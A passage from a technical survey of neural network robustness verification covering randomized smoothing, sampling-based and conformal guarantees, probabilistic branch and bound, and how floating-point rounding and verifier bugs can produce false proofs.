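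Smoothing avoids the limit on queries because it changes the classifier. A narrow dip in the base network's margin affects only a tiny share of the noisy copies, so it can't change the majority vote. The dip remains in the base network. If the base network has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01 and noise almost never hits such points, the smoothed classifier can have a certified radius of 3.8σ while the base network's safe radius is at most 0.01. The certificate therefore applies only to a system that predicts with the smoothed classifier.

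Randomized smoothing is also much less suited to L-infinity than to L2. For n inputs, an L2 radius of r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√n. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 input values, an L2 radius of 0.5 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step. In 2020, Kumar and co-authors proved that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify must shrink in this way as n grows.

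Researchers have since applied smoothing to networks that label every pixel of an image. Hashemi and colleagues describe SegCertify, which sets a threshold τ, certifies a pixel only if one label has a probability of at least τ under noise, and abstains on the rest. All certified pixels share the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.169 when σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

Certifying many pixels at once requires stronger evidence for each pixel. For a single pixel with τ = 0.75 and a permitted error rate of 0.001, 25 noisy copies are enough if the network gives the pixel the same label in all of them. For a label map of 256 × 512 pixels, dividing the permitted error equally among the pixels raises this to 65. Pixels whose labels are unstable under noise are a bigger practical problem. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, SegCertify abstained on 7 per cent of pixels at a radius of 0.169 and on 39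 per cent at 0.822. AdaptiveCertify, a 2024 refinement, reduced abstentions to 5 and 28 per cent.

### Relaxations tightened by sampling

In 2025, Marzari and colleagues proposed PT-LiRPA, which replaces a linear relaxation's loose ranges for the hidden units with estimates from random samples. It runs the network on random inputs from the region, records the smallest and largest value that enters each ReLU unit, and fits the relaxation's lines to that range. Finally, it minimises the resulting linear function over the whole region, as CROWN does.

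In the PT-LiRPA paper's example with two inputs, the exact output range is −33 to 18.89, and CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. PT-LiRPA raises the lower bound to −34.9 and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

The samples are random, so the bounds can be wrong. Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees. The first, based on a 1942 result by Wilks, is that the sampled range contains at least a chosen share of all values, with a chosen confidence. For 99 per cent confidence and a share of 99.9 per cent, their formula requires 4,603 samples. That number is correct for one end of the range, but it gives only about 94 per cent confidence for both ends together. Reaching 99 per cent for both takes about 6,600 samples.

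Covering all the units of a network at once takes far more samples. With 2,048 hidden units, the paper's formula requires about 25 million samples per unit for the same confidence and share. The experiments used 350,000, for which the formula guarantees a share of only about 93 per cent of the region. The rest of the region may still contain adversarial examples.

The second guarantee is meant to cover every input in the region with 99 per cent confidence. It widens each sampled range by an amount calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. The calculation is valid in the limit of very many samples, more than can be drawn for images. For example, a unit that adds up 784 pixels, each of which may change by up to 0.01, can change by up to 7.84 in either direction when all the pixels change together. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the largest change found in 350,000 samples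 is only about 0.75. The sampled range would have to become about ten times as wide to cover every input, but in tests on digit networks with that many samples, the average widening was about 8 per cent.

A program can compute the exact range of a first-layer unit like this one without sampling. Deeper units, however, also depend on many inputs that random changes rarely push in the same direction. Even in the two-input example, the widened sampled output range reached only 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89. Marzari and colleagues mention this as a reason for combining sampling with a relaxation.

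The combination is more reliable than sampling the output directly, because the last step still covers the whole region and the relaxation adds some slack. In a test on one digit with a network of two 1,024-unit layers, all ten output ranges contained the exact ranges found by integer programming and were tighter than those from α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with adjustable slopes.

On networks that classify digits and photographs, PT-LiRPA's reported radii, averaged over ten images per network, were up to 3.62 times those of CROWN. PT-LiRPA also gave larger radii than randomized smoothing on six of the seven networks, but the two methods certify different classifiers.

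Marzari and colleagues also added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four sets of tasks from the verification competitions of 2022 and 2023.

| Task set | Solved without sampling | Solved with sampling | Total seconds without | Total seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, one property | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 26 | 16 |
| Small lattice networks | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 90 | 92 |
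| Photographs with uneven brightness | 70 of 72 | 72 of 72 | 1,554 | 409 |
| TinyImageNet | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 1,430 | 426 |

All eight additional answers were "safe", and no exact verifier has confirmed them. Ranges that are too narrow would also produce more "safe" answers in less time, so the table alone can't show that these eight are correct.

### Conformal guarantees for image segmentation

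Hashemi and colleagues use conformal inference, which predicts the range of a new value from the ranking of earlier ones. If a program draws 8,000 values at random from the same source and takes the second largest as a threshold, then with 99.7 per cent confidence, at least 99.9 per cent of future values will fall below it. This holds for any distribution, so it holds however complicated the network is.

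A network that labels pixels produces millions of scores, which the method must reduce to one value per image. The simplest version divides each score's distance from its average by the largest deviation seen in a separate training sample, and keeps the largest ratio. The threshold then defines a box of possible scores. A pixel counts as robust if its original label scores higher than every other label everywhere in the box.

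In millions of dimensions, such a box can be far too large. The 2025 method therefore starts from the smallest convex set that contains the outputs for up to 4,000 sampled inputs. It first compresses the outputs to fewer dimensions, then moves each new output to the nearest point of this set. Conformal inference bounds the error from both steps, and the program enlarges the set by that bound. These errors are usually much smaller than the scores, so the final range is tighter.

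The analysis took an average of 18.3 minutes on a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters and 8.3 million output scores. It took 5.6 minutes on a network that outlines lungs in X-rays. In a smaller test with two outputs and a permitted failure rate of 100 per million, 12 of a million new random inputs fell outside the predicted set.

The guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random from the chosen distribution, which was uniform in these experiments. An attacker can pick an input from the remaining 0.1 per cent. Hashemi and colleagues suggest extending the method to worst-case distributions in future work.

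This restriction explains why the simple conformal method left far fewer pixels undecided than the smoothing method SegCertify. On the same Cityscapes network, the conformal method left 0.064 per cent undecided at a radius of 0.169 and 0.076 per cent at 0.822, while SegCertify abstained on 7 and 39 per cent. The images have 6.3 million input numbers, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a random change of length 0.822 alters a typical number by about a twelfth of one brightness step. Such weak noise changes very few labels. SegCertify's certificate applies to the smoothed network, but it covers every change of that length, including those an attacker would choose. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ in form.

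### Branch and bound on a failure probability

*BaB-prob* (2025) also assumes random inputs, but it uses the network's weights to bound the probability of failure. It uses branch and bound to check whether that probability is below a given limit, splitting on ReLU units as a deterministic verifier does.

For example, suppose both inputs to the two-input network with the margin ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2.5) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) are uniformly distributed between −1.5 and 1.5, and the question is whether the margin is below zero less than 10 per cent of the time. A deterministic verifier would only report a counterexample, because the safe radius of 1.25 is less than 1.5.

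Without splitting, the linear relaxation gives a margin of at least 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 1. This expression is negative on 27.8 per cent of the square, so the failure probability is at most 27.8 per cent, which doesn't answer the question. The program therefore splits on the second unit:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the unit is off and the margin can't be below zero. This half contributes nothing.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the margin is at least 2.5 − 2x₂, so a failure requires x₂ to be above 1.25. This happens on 8.0 per cent of the whole square.

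The failure probability is therefore at most 8.0 per cent, which is below the limit. This calculation uses no sampling. For larger networks, each part is a region defined by many linear constraints, and its probability may have no simple formula. If a program estimates these probabilities from samples, the verdict again holds only with high confidence.

*BaB-prob* proves that its procedure is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The experiments covered untrained networks, digit and photograph classifiers, and tasks from the 2025 verification competition. The paper reports that the procedure outperformed earlier probabilistic verifiers on problems with medium to high input dimensions.

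## When a proof does not cover the deployed network

A verifier proves its bound for a mathematical function that adds and multiplies exact real numbers. The program that runs the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 32, and rounds the result of almost every operation. A bound proved for the function can therefore be false for the program.

### A sum that depends on its order

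The 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are 2s apart, where s is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The sum 1 + s lies exactly halfway between 1 and 1 + 2s, and the standard rounding rule takes it down to 1.

Suppose a network's last layer computes the margin as 1 + s + s − 1 − s. The exact result is s, which is positive, but the computed result depends on the order:

- Working from left to right, 1 + s becomes 1, and adding s again still gives 1. Subtracting 1 leaves 0, and subtracting s leaves −s. The margin is now negative, so the network's answer changes.
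- Adding the two small numbers first gives 2s, and the format can store 1 + 2s exactly. Subtracting 1 and then s leaves s, so the answer stays the same.

A layer may add thousands of products, and the network's formula does not fix their order. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. It can also change between runs when many processor cores work in parallel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites work by Shanmugavelu and co-authors, who produced adversarial inputs just by reordering such operations.

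### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can lead to false proofs. For an ordinary trained network, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also designed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

In 2021, Zombori and co-authors showed that a specially built network could make the rounding errors in a verifier's integer-programming solver large enough to produce a false proof. Szász and colleagues note that verifiers based only on bound propagation do not have this particular weakness.

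In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether a loose bound leaves enough slack to absorb the rounding. The test used a certifier by Tobler and co-authors that divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant. The certifier does all its arithmetic in exact fractions, so only the network itself rounds.

Murray searched close to the class boundaries of three image networks and collected 30 false certificates for each. Their L2 radii depended on the number format:

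| Format of the network's numbers | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Changing one pixel by one brightness step moves the image by about 4 × 10⁻³, so only the 16-bit radii reach the scale of a real change to an image. Murray also searched around ordinary test images at the radii normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3. This search found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic.

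The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors grew about a millionfold and remained after the subtraction.

The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier declared 9,549 of 10,000 test images safe at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. These are minimum counts because the search could miss adversarial examples. The risk at ordinary radii therefore seems small for someone who trains their own network, but it is larger for someone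 who certifies weights from a stranger.

### Verifying the deployed network

Szász and colleagues define the problem that a verifier would have to solve for a running system. For every machine-representable input in the region, the margin must not be negative for any output the system could produce, under any possible order of operations, however unlikely. The definition also includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware and the software.

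Many verifiers use outward rounding to protect their own calculations. They compute an interval for each number, round its lower end down and its upper end up, and so never lose the exact value. For the five-number sum, the result depends on the order in which the verifier adds:

- If it adds the two small numbers first, no step needs rounding and the interval contains only s. This is correct for the exact sum, but a program that adds from left to right gets −s.
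- If it adds from left to right, the interval runs from −s to 3s and contains both results.

Szász and colleagues prove the general version of this. Interval arithmetic covers the program's output if the program always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order. If the order can vary, the interval may miss possible outputs. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always produce the smallest output. They suspect that finding the smallest output is NP-hard but do not prove it. They extend the result to zonotopes and to the bounds that CROWN uses, because both reduce to a form of interval arithmetic for a sum of constants.

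They tested this by hiding small detectors in a digit classifier. Each detector adds constants whose computed sum depends on the number format or the order of addition. When the sum takes a particular value, the detector changes the network's answers, and accuracy falls from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. They ran the detectors that depend on addition order in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed together).

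With one detector, the network running in PyTorch on a GPU was 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent accurate when it processed one.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. The verifiers included the integer program of Tjeng and colleagues and two branch-and-bound methods from the CROWN family.

| What the detector responds to | Where it changed the answers | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
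|---|---|---|
| Number format | in the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues conclude that none of these verifiers is sound in deployment, although several are sound in theory for the exact function. The evidence is strongest for the first and third rows, where the network actually misbehaved. The last row shows a failure under their strict definition, but none of their environments used an order that triggered the detector. The number-format test gave each verifier a network that misbehaved in a format the verifier did not use, so running the verifier and the network in the same format would avoid that attack.

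### Bugs that produce false proofs

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming mistake. These mistakes are hard to notice when no other tool can solve the same task. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set of vision transformer tasks, and no competitor found a counterexample. The organisers later found that the results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

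In *SoundnessBench* (2024), Zhou, Shen and colleagues built tests with known answers. They chose a random point near the edge of each region and trained a network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept a counterexample only if neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. They also included tasks without planted counterexamples so that developers could not assume every task was unsafe.

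Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs:

| Verifier | Kind of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | up to 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | up to 10 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation | 10 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling replaces each block of values with its average, and both tools used a library that assumed the blocks never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could run the transformer tasks.

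Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would therefore have been weak evidence in these cases, because the two tools shared the faulty code.

The competition now includes a version of these tests. Every task in the 2025 set had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 set had 60 tasks, only some of them unsafe. α,β-CROWN solved 59 and got one wrong, while NeuralSAT solved 27 and got eight wrong.

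These error counts combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect results for a new tool called Agate across the whole regular track. Its developer blames a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples Agate reported.

A false proof can still go unnoticed. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks in the vision transformer set, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full points because no tool found a counterexample. Its proofs may all be correct, but any false ones would have earned the same points.

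### What the remedies cost

Murray allows for rounding by keeping the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounding how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. If the computed margin at the original input is m and rounding can change a margin by at most D, the exact margin there is at least m − D. At another input in the ball, the computed margin can be up to D below the exact margin. The certified radius therefore falls from m/L to (m − 2D)/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant. With m = 1, L = 5 and D = 0.01, it falls from 0.2 to 0.196.

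An allowance can also cover an unknown order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, a textbook bound that holds for any order limits the error in a sum of n numbers to about (n − 1)s times the sum of their absolute values. For the five-number sum, this gives about 8s. The exact margin is only s, so a certifier that uses this bound would refuse to certify the input. This avoids certifying an input that the network could get wrong in one order, but the certifier would also refuse when the network uses an order that gives the correct answer.

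Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted. Accounting for rounding reduced verified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where measurements of the network in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the loss. GPUPoly, another verifier that accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray's method covers only fully connected networks and excludes activations such as sigmoid, which computers cannot evaluate without rounding.

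**Formally verified certifiers.** A computer can check a proof that a certifier's code follows its specification. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler and co-authors did this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. This is practical because the certifier only multiplies the layers' constants and compares the result with the margin, but that product is a loose bound. Computing the constants with exact fractions is also very slow for large networks. Murray does the same computation in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error so that the result is never too small.

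Even with a formal proof, some parts have to be trusted without one. The Dafny proof takes the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality as an axiom, which is harmless because the inequality is true. Murray proved his theorems with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without a formal proof.

Large neural network verifiers are complex, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls directly verifying a mature one close to infeasible. A verifier can instead output a proof certificate, a record of the steps behind its result that a much simpler program can check.

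For the two-input network from the discussion of exact verification, a certificate for radius 1 would list two cases, with the second unit on or off, and the bound of 0.5 on the margin in each. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the result is then only as reliable as the checker.

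The main drawback of these proofs is their size, because a search that ends in a million cases needs an argument for each one. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions of 37 to 82 per cent in proof size and 30 to 88 per cent in checking time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes shorter proofs that verify a simplified network and show that it includes every behaviour of the original.

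Few verifiers produce certificates, and most of those that do use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in the standard Alethe format, and reports that the proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such a certificate protects against bugs and rounding in the verifier, but it covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic unless it also models the network's rounding.

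**Verifying the program itself.** General software verifiers can analyse the network's code, including how each operation rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but raised 69 false alarms in the same set-up. ESBMC made no errors in its best set-up but answered only 162 tasks. Such a proof covers only the order of operations in the code, so it may not hold for a different library or processor.

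### Sampling and adversarial examples

Rounding affects certificates based on random samples differently. The theorem behind randomized smoothing holds for any base network, including one that rounds, provided that the deployed system uses the same network. The problem is the noise, which the theorem assumes can take any real value, while a computer can produce only finitely many values.

Suppose a program draws its noise in multiples of 0.001 and adds it to a pixel of brightness 0.5. Every noisy value is then a multiple of 0.001, but none would be if an attacker first raised the pixel by 0.0005. A base network built to detect this difference could output "cat" for the original image and "dog" for the altered one. It would classify all 100,000 noisy copies of the original as "cat", which gives a certified radius of 3.8σ even though an adversarial example lies only 0.0005 away. More samples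 would not reveal the error, because the network would classify them as "cat" too.

Number formats used in practice are much finer than this, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. Still, the stated error probability does not cover this failure. One remedy is to restrict the inputs and the noise to the same grid and use a theorem for noise on that grid.

Conformal guarantees depend less on the arithmetic because they use only the running program's outputs. They account for its rounding errors as long as later runs use the same hardware and settings.

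If the deployed system misclassifies a valid input, that input is an adversarial example regardless of how a verifier models the arithmetic. Rounding errors or bugs in the verifier don't change this. Under the definition of Szász and colleagues, one wrong answer is enough to disprove robustness, even if the next run gives the right one, because the definition covers every output the system could produce.

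A counterexample has to be checked on the deployed system, since one found on a 64-bit copy may fail on the 32-bit original. Rounding in the distance calculation can also make a point just outside the region seem to lie inside it. The 2026 competition therefore requires the input to satisfy the specification exactly and runs the network in a fixed software environment. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.
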